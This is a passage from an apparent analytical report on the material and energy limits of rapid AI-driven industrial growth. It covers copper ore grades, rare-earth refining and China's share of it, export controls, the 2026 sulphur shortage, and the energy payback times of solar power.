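| Today | 800 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Binder starts from a current grade of 0.5%, which gives the multipliers in the fourth column. Other sources give higher averages. *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production* gives 1.7% for 1930, 1.3% for 1970 and 0.7% for 2010, and Koppelaar and Koppelaar cite 0.76% for 2014. Starting from 0.7% raises the multipliers by about 40%, as the last column shows. However, the right comparison is with the mines that companies are opening now, which tend to have poorer ore than the old ones, so 0.5% may be about right.

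The tenfold row is much less reliable than the others. It requires another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, more than all identified and undiscovered deposits hold. Its grade of 0.15% is also below Binder's practical floor of 0.2% for milling and flotation, where Binder expects the smooth curve to break down. An economy that doubled every year would reach the tenfold point in a little over three years. Well before then, manufacturers would have to use aluminium for much of what they now make from copper.

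### Why the bulk metals are the easy ones

The same appendix gives mining cost multipliers for other metals, again without any allowance for better technology.

| Metal | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Transport and infrastructure |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Electricity for smelting |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Permits |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Falling grades |
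| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Very little rich ore |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Unwanted rare earths |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Tiny output from few districts |

Iron ore contains 30 to 65% iron, so a company that moved from the best ore to the worst would handle only about twice as much rock per tonne of iron. Iron ore resources exceed 800 billion tonnes, over 300 times yearly output. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and if bauxite ran short, producers could turn to clay. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so its supply depends much more on electricity generation than on ore deposits.

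These two metals also dominate industry's use of materials. In Fizaine and Court's figures for 2012, steel and aluminium account for about four-fifths of the energy used to produce metals. An economy mostly making machines and buildings would need steel above all, and iron ore grades would hardly fall over the first few doublings.

Nickel is at the other extreme. Binder cites a study in which the richest tenth of the grade range holds only 1.7% of nickel resources, compared with 15 to 20% for iron and zinc, so nickel miners soon have to mine poorer ore.

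The table is based on the assumption that demand for each metal grows in step with the economy. This is doubtful for lithium and dysprosium, because an economy full of robots and electric vehicles could need far more batteries and magnets per unit of output. Lithium demand could then pass ten times today's level long before the economy had grown tenfold.

### Metals that depend on other metals

Gallium is twice as common in the crust as lead, but its atoms are so close in size to aluminium's that they nearly always occur in aluminium minerals. Producers therefore recover it as a by-product of refining bauxite. According to the output figures in Fizaine and Court, the world produced about 220,000 tonnes of aluminium for every tonne of gallium in 2012, so even a large rise in the gallium price would give an aluminium company little reason to mine more bauxite.

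Supply can still grow without new mines. The crust contains roughly 4,000 tonnes of aluminium per tonne of gallium. If bauxite has a similar ratio, refiners were recovering only about one-fiftieth of the gallium that passed through their plants. They could raise output many times over by installing recovery equipment. This matters for computing because data centre construction could add up to 11% to gallium demand by 2030, compared with about 2% for copper, according to forecasts cited by FP Analytics (2025).

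Cobalt supply is less flexible. Nearly all cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, and most of the cobalt from copper mines comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that Congolese export restrictions helped push cobalt prices up by about 130% between January 2025 and April 2026. Cobalt output is hard to raise unless demand for copper or nickel also rises, though many batteries now contain no cobalt.

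If output of every metal doubled each year, output of by-products would double too. Shortages appear when demand for a by-product grows faster than demand for its host metal. Replacing copper with aluminium, for instance, would increase the potential supply of gallium but reduce the supply of copper's by-products. Sometimes producers of the host metal depend on the by-products. The IEA finds that copper, zinc and lead smelters increasingly rely on by-product sales because the fees they charge for processing ore have collapsed.

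Rare earths have a related difficulty, which the industry calls the balance problem. They occur together in proportions fixed by the deposit, so a mine can't produce one without the others. The strongest permanent magnets contain 2 to 4% dysprosium by mass when they have to work at high temperatures, as in many electric motors. Dysprosium comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar.

Binder estimates that producers would have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium they want. A tonne of magnets with 30 kilograms of dysprosium would then require 1.5 to 3 tonnes of mixed rare earths, far more than the magnets contain. Producers would soon run out of buyers for the surplus. At present that would make the mine unprofitable, because sales of the unwanted metals have to cover part of its costs. An economy that badly needed dysprosium could pay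 for the whole process and stockpile the rest. This would be wasteful but affordable. The IEA calculates that even a tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

Iridium is scarcer still. The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes a year. One type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt, so a year's output would be enough for only about 19 gigawatts. Alkaline electrolysers need no iridium.

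### Technology against falling grades

Copper became cheaper over the twentieth century even though ore grades fell from about 2% to 0.8%. Koppelaar and Koppelaar report that the US price, in 2013 dollars, fell from about $8,000 a tonne at the start of the century to $4,200 in the early 1920s, as flotation spread and mines grew larger. It rose to $6,800 in the mid-1970s, then fell to $2,350 in 1999. Cheaper oil contributed to the second fall, as did a new leaching process that let companies extract copper from material they had earlier thrown away. Smelters also cut their energy use about thirtyfold after 1900.

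Energy data point the same way. *Decreasing ore grades in global metallic mining* (2016) found that average copper grades fell by about 25% in ten years, while the mines' energy use rose by 46% and their production by 30%. Energy per unit of output therefore rose by only about 12%. With unchanged technology, the 1/G rule would have raised the energy for handling rock by a third. (Binder cites the 46% without the growth in production, which makes the effect of poorer ore look much larger.)

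Since 2000 the record has been less encouraging. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that grades at South American mines fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and that costs at the world's most expensive mines rose by 37% between 2019 and 2025. Copper passed $14,000 a tonne in May 2026, according to the mining.com article *Acid test*. That is roughly $10,000 in 2013 dollars, which is higher than the price in 1900. Falling grades only partly explain the high price. Accidents and floods at large mines also cut supply in 2025, and war in the Middle East then cut off much of the sulphur that producers need to make acid for leaching.

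Technology has thus roughly kept up with falling grades for over a century, which is good evidence that a modest further decline would be manageable. An industrial explosion would leave much less time to adapt. Binder's figures imply that a fivefold expansion would halve the grade again, and with yearly doubling that expansion would take a little over two years. AI might invent a better process quickly, but companies would still have to build the equipment and install it at hundreds of mines.

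### Forecasts of a copper shortage

Copper demand outgrows supply in the two most prominent recent forecasts, even without any industrial explosion. The IEA's 2026 outlook projects that mined copper will fall about 25% short of what the world needs in 2035. S&P Global warns of a 10-million-tonne gap in 2040, which would be 24% of demand.

The IEA assumes that governments keep to today's policies, and bases supply on the current list of projects, leaving out Resolution because of its legal disputes. It lowered its estimate from 30% mainly because projects in Congo and Zambia had advanced. Demand in this scenario grows from almost 28 million tonnes in 2025 to about 35 million in 2040, or 1.5% a year.

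S&P Global's forecast of 42 million tonnes is higher because the company expects faster growth in power grids, electric vehicles and data centres. For supply, it counts 90 to 100% of the planned output of projects their owners have committed to, 65% for probable projects and 40% for possible ones. Mines would then produce 22 million tonnes in 2040, and recycling another 10 million. The 22 million includes these new projects, according to the notes to the study's charts, although the study's summary describes it as supply without new mines. Existing mines alone would produce about 17 million.

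Most of S&P Global's gap comes from its demand forecast. If demand grew only as fast as the IEA expects, the same supply would leave a gap of about 3 million tonnes. S&P Global says its analysis is independent, but mining companies including BHP, Rio Tinto and Resolution Copper supported the study, and they stand to gain from the faster permits it recommends.

Copper use can't exceed the available supply, so neither gap will appear in the form predicted. Prices would rise first, and some buyers would drop out while more mines opened. Lists of known projects also tend to understate supply ten or fifteen years ahead, because companies haven't yet announced many of the expansions they will make. S&P Global itself finds that companies have added 400 million tonnes of copper to reserves and resources since 2005, largely by exploring around existing mines. But new discoveries fell from about 390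 million tonnes in the 2000s to 120 million in the 2010s, though further drilling may raise the estimates for some of the recent ones.

The forecasts are more useful as a guide to the starting point of an industrial explosion. There is little spare mining capacity, and expansion is getting more expensive. According to *Acid test*, the IEA estimates that copper mines and refineries need about $310 billion of investment through 2040. Even allowing for the replacement of exhausted mines, that implies a much higher cost per tonne of capacity than Mingomba's. The investment would pay for demand growth of only 7 million tonnes over 15 years, whereas an economy that doubled its copper output in the first year would need another 23 million.

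## Refining capacity and its concentration in a few countries

Copper mines produce too little to keep the world's smelters fully supplied. The annual benchmark fee that smelters charge mining companies fell to zero in 2026, the lowest ever, according to the IEA. By 30 October the spot market fee was minus $246 a tonne, according to the Russian trade journal *Metallurgichesky Byulleten* (2026), so smelters were in effect paying to process the mines' copper. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025.

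For rare earths, the shortage is in refining. Many countries have ore, but China refined about 85% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2025. After it restricted exports that April, some carmakers abroad had to stop production because they couldn't get magnets.

A country that loses access to refined metal can't expand its factories for long, however much ore it has. The concentration of refining therefore affects which countries can grow and how easily others can interrupt that growth. It would cap global growth only if no country, including those that already have most of the refineries, could build new ones quickly.

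### From concentrate to magnet

Refiners remove impurities until a material meets a manufacturer's specification. Chipmakers want gallium that is at least 99.9999% pure, and magnet makers want individual rare earths that contain very little of the others. A plant designed for one metal can rarely switch to another, so idle copper smelters cannot relieve a shortage of dysprosium.

Rare earths go through more steps than most metals. A mill first grinds and concentrates the ore, as with copper. The minerals in the concentrate resist ordinary acid, so the plant has to crack them, usually by roasting them with strong sulphuric acid or cooking them in caustic soda. The rare earths then dissolve, and the plant removes iron, radioactive thorium and other unwanted elements.

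This leaves a solution of a dozen or more rare earths, which are hard to separate because their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. In solvent extraction, a tank stirs the solution with an oily liquid that picks up one rare earth slightly more readily than its neighbour in the periodic table. The two liquids then settle into layers and flow to the next tanks in opposite directions.

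If each stage improves the ratio of two metals by a factor β, then n stages improve it by at most βⁿ. Splitting an equal mixture into two products that are each 99.9% pure means going from a ratio of 1:999 at one end of the line to 999:1 at the other, so

n = ln(999 × 999) / ln β

With β = 1.5, a plausible value for a difficult pair, this takes about 34 stages. That is a theoretical minimum, which assumes that nearly all the metal keeps circulating and almost none leaves as product. A working line needs more stages. A plant that separates many elements also needs a line for each split, so it has hundreds of tanks.

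The plant then precipitates each rare earth out of its solution and heats it to make an oxide. Electric current in a bath of molten salt turns the oxide into metal. A furnace melts the metal with iron and boron and pours the alloy onto a cold spinning wheel, where it sets as thin flakes. Magnet makers grind the flakes to a fine powder, press it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and bake it solid. For magnets that must work at high temperatures, they may let dysprosium or terbium seep in along the boundaries between the grains, which uses less of these scarce metals than mixing them into the whole alloy.

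### How long a new refinery takes

The Australian company Lynas made its first rare earths at a new plant in Malaysia in early 2013, after about two years of construction and a long dispute over radioactive waste. In the year to June 2017 it produced about 16,000 tonnes of oxides, still short of the 22,000 the plant was meant to make. MP Materials restarted separation at Mountain Pass in California in 2023. The next year it made about 1,300 tonnes of the main magnet oxide, a mixture of neodymium and praseodymium, at a plant designed for about 6,000.

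Part of the delay is physical, because operators have to fill a long line of tanks with metal before anything pure comes out, and a change at one end can take weeks to show at the other. Each ore also contains a different mixture, so settings from one plant don't carry over exactly to another. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* describes adjusting a plant's settings as often slow, even for companies that already have the equipment. Customers then test the product before they rely on it. MiningSee's *Rare earth separation outside China* reports that this approval can take up to several years for magnet materials and that lenders usually plan for late revenue.

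Experienced companies can be faster. Neo Performance Materials started a new line for dysprosium and terbium in Estonia in April 2026, and SMM's *Neo Performance Materials Commissions Rare Earth Extraction Line in Estonia* (2026) reports that it was already running at design capacity. But Neo added the line to a plant that has separated rare earths since Soviet times. Judging from these few cases, a newcomer will probably need two or three years for construction and several more to reach full output, while a company with trained staff and a working site could avoid much of the delay after construction.

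### Where refining is concentrated

*China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, gives China's shares from the IEA's 2026 outlook. The gallium figure comes directly from the IEA.

| Material | China's share of refining | Equipment that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-grade graphite | 94% | Batteries for robots, vehicles and power storage |
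| Gallium | Over 90% | Radio and power chips, lasers for data links |
| Magnet rare earths | 84% | Robot motors, wind turbines, hard drives |
| Cobalt | 76% | Some batteries, alloys for gas turbines |
| Lithium | 74% | Batteries |
| Copper | 47% | Transformers, cables, motors |
| Nickel | 31% | Stainless steel, some batteries |

The nickel figure understates China's influence. Indonesia is the largest refiner, and Chinese-owned companies control about three-quarters of its capacity.

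Robots are the equipment most exposed to this concentration, because a typical robot needs both strong magnets in its joints and graphite in its battery. AI processors are mostly silicon and depend less on gallium, but the factories that make them use other materials refined in only a few countries. Tungsten, for example, connects transistors to the wiring above them, and yttrium compounds protect the chambers where plasma etches the chips. Optical fibre needs germanium, which is hard to replace in high-performance fibre.

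Power equipment depends on both concentrated and widely spread supply chains. Wind turbines often use rare-earth magnets, and Chinese companies make most of the silicon wafers for solar panels. Transformers and cables mainly need copper, aluminium and steel, which many countries refine. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, expect power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity to constrain data centres more than chips do. If so, much of the material data centres need is in the less concentrated half of the table.

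Refining has become slightly more concentrated overall. The three largest refining countries' combined share, averaged over copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths, rose from about 82% in 2020 to 86% in 2024, according to the IEA's *Critical Minerals*. The average share of the largest refiner alone rose from 68% in 2020 to 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook. The largest refiner's share of rare earths fell, and without rare earths the average would be 72%.

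### Why the plants are in China

Cost explains more of China's large share of refining than geology does. The IEA finds that refineries outside the leading country cost between 20% and over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run. China mines only 2 to 8% of the world's copper, cobalt and nickel ore, so its own deposits explain little of its share of refining.

Chinese refiners are close to both high-volume equipment suppliers and the magnet and battery factories that buy their output. They often have cheap electricity. A large metals industry also produces useful by-products. Gallium, for example, comes mainly from aluminium plants, and China makes more than half of the world's aluminium. BOFIT attributes the rest of China's advantage in refining largely to decades of government-supported investment. Chinese companies invested roughly $120 billion in mining abroad between 2023 and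 2025.

Pollution rules also helped move rare earth refining to China. Cracking and separation leave acidic and sometimes radioactive waste. Mountain Pass stopped separating rare earths in 1998 after its wastewater pipeline leaked, while Chinese plants expanded for years under looser rules.

China also has most of the know-how. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for the step that spreads dysprosium along grain boundaries. Its equipment reportedly costs more than ten times the price in China, and patents cover much of the process. China has also restricted exports of rare-earth processing technology, so a newcomer can't simply hire a Chinese firm to build the plant.

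Investors outside China want customers before they pay for a plant, but customers want to see a working plant before they sign, according to Industrial Info's *IEA highlights strengthening rare earth supply chains*. GTR's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* explains that the lack of reliable prices outside China makes long-term contracts even harder to agree.

Full automation would weaken several of these advantages, though local objections to radioactive waste would remain. AI could work out much of the missing know-how, and robots could build the specialised machines. If new refineries lacked customers, a government that wanted the metal badly enough could buy the output itself.

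### What export controls have done

China announced export licences for gallium and germanium in July 2023 and has since extended its controls to many other materials.

| Chinese control | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
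| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, and battery materials | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The export licensing rules China introduced in April 2025 caused the most visible disruption. Exports of the seven rare earths and magnets containing them fell sharply in April and May while companies waited for approval. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki paused production of its Swift car in Japan. China then granted more licences, and exports recovered over the following months.

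The October controls would have gone much further, because they also applied to parts made in other countries. China suspended them for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Later that month China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licences still cover dysprosium and terbium.

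Because of the controls, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in spring 2026, and germanium almost three times as much. Carmakers could absorb such prices because rare earths are a small part of a car's cost, but they stopped production in 2025 because rare-earth magnets didn't arrive.

The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) estimates that full enforcement of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $3 trillion of car production. Output on this scale can depend on a few thousand tonnes of metal. Actual losses would probably be much smaller than the estimate, since China would approve some exports and manufacturers would draw on stocks or redesign products.

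Stockpiles are a cheap defence against short interruptions. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that a reserve covering a year of exposed rare-earth and magnet imports would cost countries outside China around $200 million a year to run. Rapid growth in demand would weaken that protection. If use doubled every year, a reserve equal to one year of today's use would last about nine months, or about five if the interruption came a year later and nobody had added to the reserve.

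### The sulphur shock of 2026

Refineries also need chemicals, and the most important is sulphuric acid. Producers use it to leach copper, to dissolve nickel and cobalt from Indonesian ore, and to crack rare-earth concentrate. Much of the acid comes from sulphur removed from oil and gas. The Middle East supplies about a quarter of the world's sulphur, and half of the seaborne sulphur trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which closed during the war that began in February 2026.

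The price of sulphur in China's Shandong province rose from 4,180 yuan a tonne in January to a record 10,354 on 16 June, according to SMM's *China's Sulphuric Acid Production and Sulphur/Sulphuric Acid Imports & Exports* (2026). The price of sulphuric acid from copper smelters rose less, by about 92%, because smelters make it from their own waste gas. China curbed acid exports in May to protect its own users, and exports had practically stopped by June. This passed the shortage on to countries that had bought Chinese acid.

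In Zambia, the copper producer Jubilee Metals reported that its acid costs had more than tripled, and output at its Sable refinery fell from 361 to 250 tonnes in a quarter. SMM's *Sulphuric Acid Shortage* (2026) also links the acid shortage to a 35% fall in Zambia's small-scale copper production in the first half of the year, though such production can fall for other reasons. CRU's *Nickel HPAL cost curve hit by war and weather* (2026) notes higher costs at Indonesian nickel plants that use acid.

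The worst of the disruption from the Middle East conflict passed within months. By August, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were again supplying over 40% of Indonesia's sulphur imports, according to customs data in SMM's *Indonesia's Sulphur and Sulphuric Acid Import and Export Data for August* (2026). Chinese sulphuric acid prices in early November were 30% below their July peak. Nkomfe's *Mining sector not as badly affected by Middle East conflict* (2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie judged the damage to metals markets to be contained.

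Sulphur is abundant, so this interruption is little evidence about the maximum rate of growth. An industrial explosion could still run short of acid if it took most of its new energy from the sun, because demand for acid would multiply while oil and gas companies produced little more sulphur than today. Producers could go back to roasting pyrite, a common mineral of iron and sulphur, but they would have to build the plants.

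### How quickly others can copy a refinery

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when Chinese shipments largely stopped for about two months during a dispute over a fishing boat. The government paid companies to use less, and state-backed investors lent Lynas $250 million to develop its Australian mine and Malaysian plant. The IEA credits these policies with cutting Japan's rare-earth demand to 30% below its 2010 level. By common estimates, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90% to around 60% in the decade after 2010.

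That is slow, and Japan was still vulnerable when China tightened controls in January 2026 on goods with possible military uses. But the slow pace is weak evidence about how fast refining can grow, because the incentive soon disappeared. Rare-earth prices crashed after 2011, and anyone who had rushed to build ten refineries would have lost a great deal of money. Molycorp, which then owned Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015.

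Since 2025 the incentive has been stronger. China's share of magnet rare-earth refining fell from 91% in 2024 to about 85% in 2025, so the rest of the world's share rose from 9% to about 15%. Unless total output shrank, refiners outside China increased production by about two-thirds in a year. They started from a small base, and much of the increase came from existing plants in the United States and Malaysia. Still, their production grew faster than in any of the peacetime mining booms described above.

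Government support accounts for part of it. The US Department of Defense has guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The company made an unexpected adjusted profit in its latest quarter (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*). Another American company, ReElement, wants to replace solvent extraction with chromatography, in which different elements pass through a packed column at different speeds. Its co-founder told S&P Global that this can match the cheapest Chinese producers on cost. The 3,000-tonne plant that ReElement plans with the South Korean company Posco would provide much better evidence than the co-founder's claim.

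Even if every planned project opens on time, China's share will still be 70% in 2035. Mines outside China could by then produce about 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, but refineries there could process less than 40,000 tonnes and magnet factories only about 18,000. Existing plants outside China, even with their planned expansions, would meet about a quarter of those countries' refining needs and less than a fifth of their magnet production needs. Closing the gaps would cost about $60 billion over ten years, including the mines. That is less than 0.01% of world GDP a year, so the slow pace reflects commercial caution more than a lack of resources.

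The wartime booms in aluminium and magnesium, which were largely booms in refining, suggest that determined governments could expand capacity much faster. At aluminium's wartime growth rate of 54% a year, countries outside China could quadruple their rare-earth refining in a little over three years and increase their magnet production sixfold in about four. These times are probably optimistic for human engineers, because rare-earth separation is harder to learn than aluminium smelting was for Alcoa in 1940.

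They would also meet only the demand expected for 2035. If demand doubled every year, refineries growing by 54% a year would fall further behind. If a refinery takes three years from payment to full output, the delay formula used for mines, with the same a = 0.8, gives a doubling time of 2.2 years for an economy made entirely of such plants. Rare-earth refineries are too small a share of the economy to limit its growth to that pace, but shortages would occur in the first few years, mostly in countries without their own refineries.

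China would have the shortest wait for new refining capacity, because it already has the plants, equipment makers and trained engineers. If an industrial explosion began in the United States, the country would have to buy Chinese magnets or spend the first years building a replacement industry. China would still need foreign copper, cobalt and nickel ore, so other countries could interrupt its growth too.

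## How fast an energy supply can reproduce itself

Smelters, refineries and robot factories all need energy, and the world's electricity supply is growing by less than 4% a year. At that pace it doubles in about 19 years, but in an industrial explosion it would have to double in about one. Building new power supplies also takes energy, so the time they need to generate as much energy as was used to build them (their energy payback time) limits how fast the supply can multiply. A supply built from today's solar panels could double roughly once a year at best. One built from much lighter panels might double in weeks, though nobody has built such panels at scale.

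### Electricity and solar power in 2026

World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, when consumption would reach 30,700 terawatt-hours.

The IEA estimates that solar power met around 70% of the growth in electricity generation in 2025. According to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours that year to about 2,800, or just over 8% of the world's electricity. No other source has ever grown by so much in a year, apart from rebounds after economic crises. The IEA also reports that battery installations rose by about 40%, to almost 110 gigawatts.

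Solar output has doubled about every three years since 2015, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported by TaiyangNews, but its growth is slowing. The 600 terawatt-hours added in 2025 raised output by 27%. The IEA expects additions of about the same size in 2026 and 2027, which would raise output by 21% and then 18%. An industrial explosion would need the annual additions to keep doubling.

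Data centres account for a small share of the growth in world electricity demand. Their electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Nachtrieb and Smith cite IEA data that put it at 1.5% of the world total in 2024. (They call this AI's consumption, though the data cover all data centres.) Together, these figures imply a rise of about 70 terawatt-hours, or one-twelfth of the growth in world demand. Buildings accounted for nearly 45% of that growth, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. But in the United States, the IEA expects data centres to drive around half of demand growth to 2030 (Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*).

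Investment in data centres is outpacing the supply of electricity. Five technology companies now invest more, mostly in data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*).

### Energy payback time as a speed limit

The embodied energy of a product is the energy it takes to make it from raw materials. If a power system has embodied energy E and delivers an average power P, its energy payback time is

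T = E/P

A fleet of such systems that puts all its output into building more of them copies itself at a rate of 1/T. Nothing can make it grow faster, so the growth rate g has to satisfy

g ≤ 1/T

Suppose a square metre of solar farm takes 350 kilowatt-hours to make and generates an average of 32 watts over day and night, or 280 kilowatt-hours a year. Its energy payback time is 350/280 = 1.25 years. The fleet can then grow at a continuous rate of at most 0.8 a year, doubling every ten months at the fastest.

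Few economies could spare all of that output. If only a share f goes into new solar farms, the growth rate falls to f/T. With half the output reinvested, the fleet in the example doubles every 21 months. Solar output grew at a continuous rate of about 0.24 in 2025. By the same formula, with a payback time of about a year, building the new panels took roughly a quarter as much energy as the existing ones produced.

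### Payback times of today's energy sources

Binder calculated a payback time for each industry from the 2017 US input-output tables, assuming full automation and factories that run around the clock. An industry's payback time is how long it must run to produce as much of its own product as its expansion uses, directly or through suppliers. The last column shows the payback times if electricity from solar farms replaces fossil fuels.

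| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback with all energy from solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Solar power is by far the slowest energy source to reproduce itself. Its energy payback time of 1.6 years limits growth to 0.64 a year, or one doubling every 13 months, and the economy as a whole would grow even more slowly.

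The difference between 30 days and 1.6 years makes solar look worse than it is, because the 30 days count only electricity. In today's economy, most of the energy used to build a power station comes from coal, oil and gas burned in steelworks, cement kilns and trucks. Once everything runs on electricity, the power sector has to supply all of that energy, whichever technology generates the electricity. Part of the difference is real, though, because solar farms need more equipment per unit of output than gas-fired plants.

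Published life-cycle studies instead add up the energy used to make each part of a solar farm. Binder finds that their results broadly agree with the tables, and estimates that today's large silicon installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them.

These studies usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity, about three units for each unit of electricity. A panel that takes three gigajoules of fuel to make and generates one gigajoule of electricity a year therefore has a payback time of one year. If the electricity is counted at its own energy content instead, the payback time is three years. Neither figure quite fits an all-electric economy, where factories would no longer lose two-thirds of their fuel's energy in generating power. The right figure should lie between the two, as 1.6 years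 does.

### A solar system built to last one year

Binder then asks how short the payback time could get using known physics and some decades of engineering progress. Better smelters could at most about halve the energy used by the best iron and aluminium plants, which already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum for turning ore into metal. Using less material could shorten the payback time far more. Most of the mass in a solar panel is there so that it can survive 25 years outdoors, and an economy that doubles every few weeks has little need for panels that last that long.

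Binder's design, published in 2026, is a plastic solar film that robots would unroll across the ground and pin down with steel staples. Perovskites, a family of crystals, absorb sunlight so strongly that the film needs only two layers of them, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Including its protective coatings, the film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly one-hundredth as much as an ordinary solar panel.

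Making a square metre of the solar film would take about 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over the day and night. The film turns a quarter of that into electricity, and dust, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. At that rate, the film would generate as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes longer. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage. An aluminium line on steel towers then takes the power 1,000 kilometres to the factories. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge, and the iron rusts as they discharge. The ore costs very little, but the batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them.

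| Part of the system | Energy to build, megajoules per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km line | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

The power line takes more energy to build than everything else combined, so the payback time depends heavily on how far the factories are from the panels. It would fall to about four days if they were next to the panels and rise to 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away.

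The ten days leave out the energy used to build the factories. A factory that runs for 30 years spreads its own embodied energy over so much output that it hardly counts. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, with an average age of 1/g, so each has made little so far and its embodied energy weighs heavily on every unit. Binder works out how many days each plant must run before it has processed as much energy as it took to build. This breakeven time is about 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell and 150 for a factory that makes silicon power switches. If a step in the process has direct payback time t and its plant has breakeven time b, the step really takes t(1 + gb). Adding up all the steps gives

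T = 10.4 + 154g

with T in days and g per day. The fastest possible growth has gT = 1, so

154g² + 10.4g = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Aluminium smelting, mostly for the power line, accounts for almost a third of the 154.

Delays add a few days to the doubling time. Materials spend time in furnaces and plating tanks, and a new solar field produces no power until sunrise. Binder allows two to three weeks to build most of the factories and up to five weeks for those that run hottest, which have to warm up slowly so that their linings don't crack. With these delays, the doubling time is about 16 days. Even with an extra 12 days at every link in the supply chain, it is still within about a month.

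A system that started at one gigawatt and doubled every 16 days would match the world's present energy use in seven and a half months. This is the fastest pace that energy alone would allow, and it assumes that nothing else runs short and that all the power goes into making more of the system.

### What nobody has demonstrated

The perovskite film is the most important uncertainty. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but they are not in large-scale production. Moisture, heat and ultraviolet light degrade them, and the design requires them to survive a year outdoors under a few hundredths of a millimetre of plastic.

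A shorter film life would add little to the payback time. If the film lasted only a month, robots would have to replace it while the fleet was still growing, and its share of the payback time would rise from 1.8 days to about 2.5. If mass-produced film were 15% efficient instead of 25%, the payback time would rise by a day or two. It would rise far more if no lightweight cell worked, because builders would then have to use something like today's silicon panels, which have a payback time of one to one and a half years. Silicon cells in lighter packaging would presumably fall in between.

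The iron-air batteries depend on a catalyst made from iron, nitrogen and carbon that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, well short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%, and the extra film needed to make up the loss would add less than half a day to the payback time. If the iron-air batteries failed completely, factories could run only in daylight, and the doubling time would rise from 16 days to 23. Lithium-ion batteries would be a poor replacement because they contain about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

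The energy figures imply only about 12 hours of storage, so several cloudy days in a row would stop many of the factories. This favours building in deserts, which are often far from ore and water.

The factories are harder to judge. Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and how long each would take to build. Per unit of energy passing through them, most of the ten plants that matter most come out one to six times lighter than their equivalents in today's economy. The truck fleet comes out 19 times lighter because it would run day and night.

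As a check, Binder repeated the calculation with today's factories and supply chains. The doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, not counting any delays.

The construction times are also optimistic. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, built in 168 days, as an example of the best current practice. If every plant took 168 days to build, with spending spread evenly over construction, Binder's equation would give a doubling time of about a month. Builders would then have to start factories for an economy 40 times larger than the existing one. Heavier plants and slower construction together would give a doubling time of about two months.

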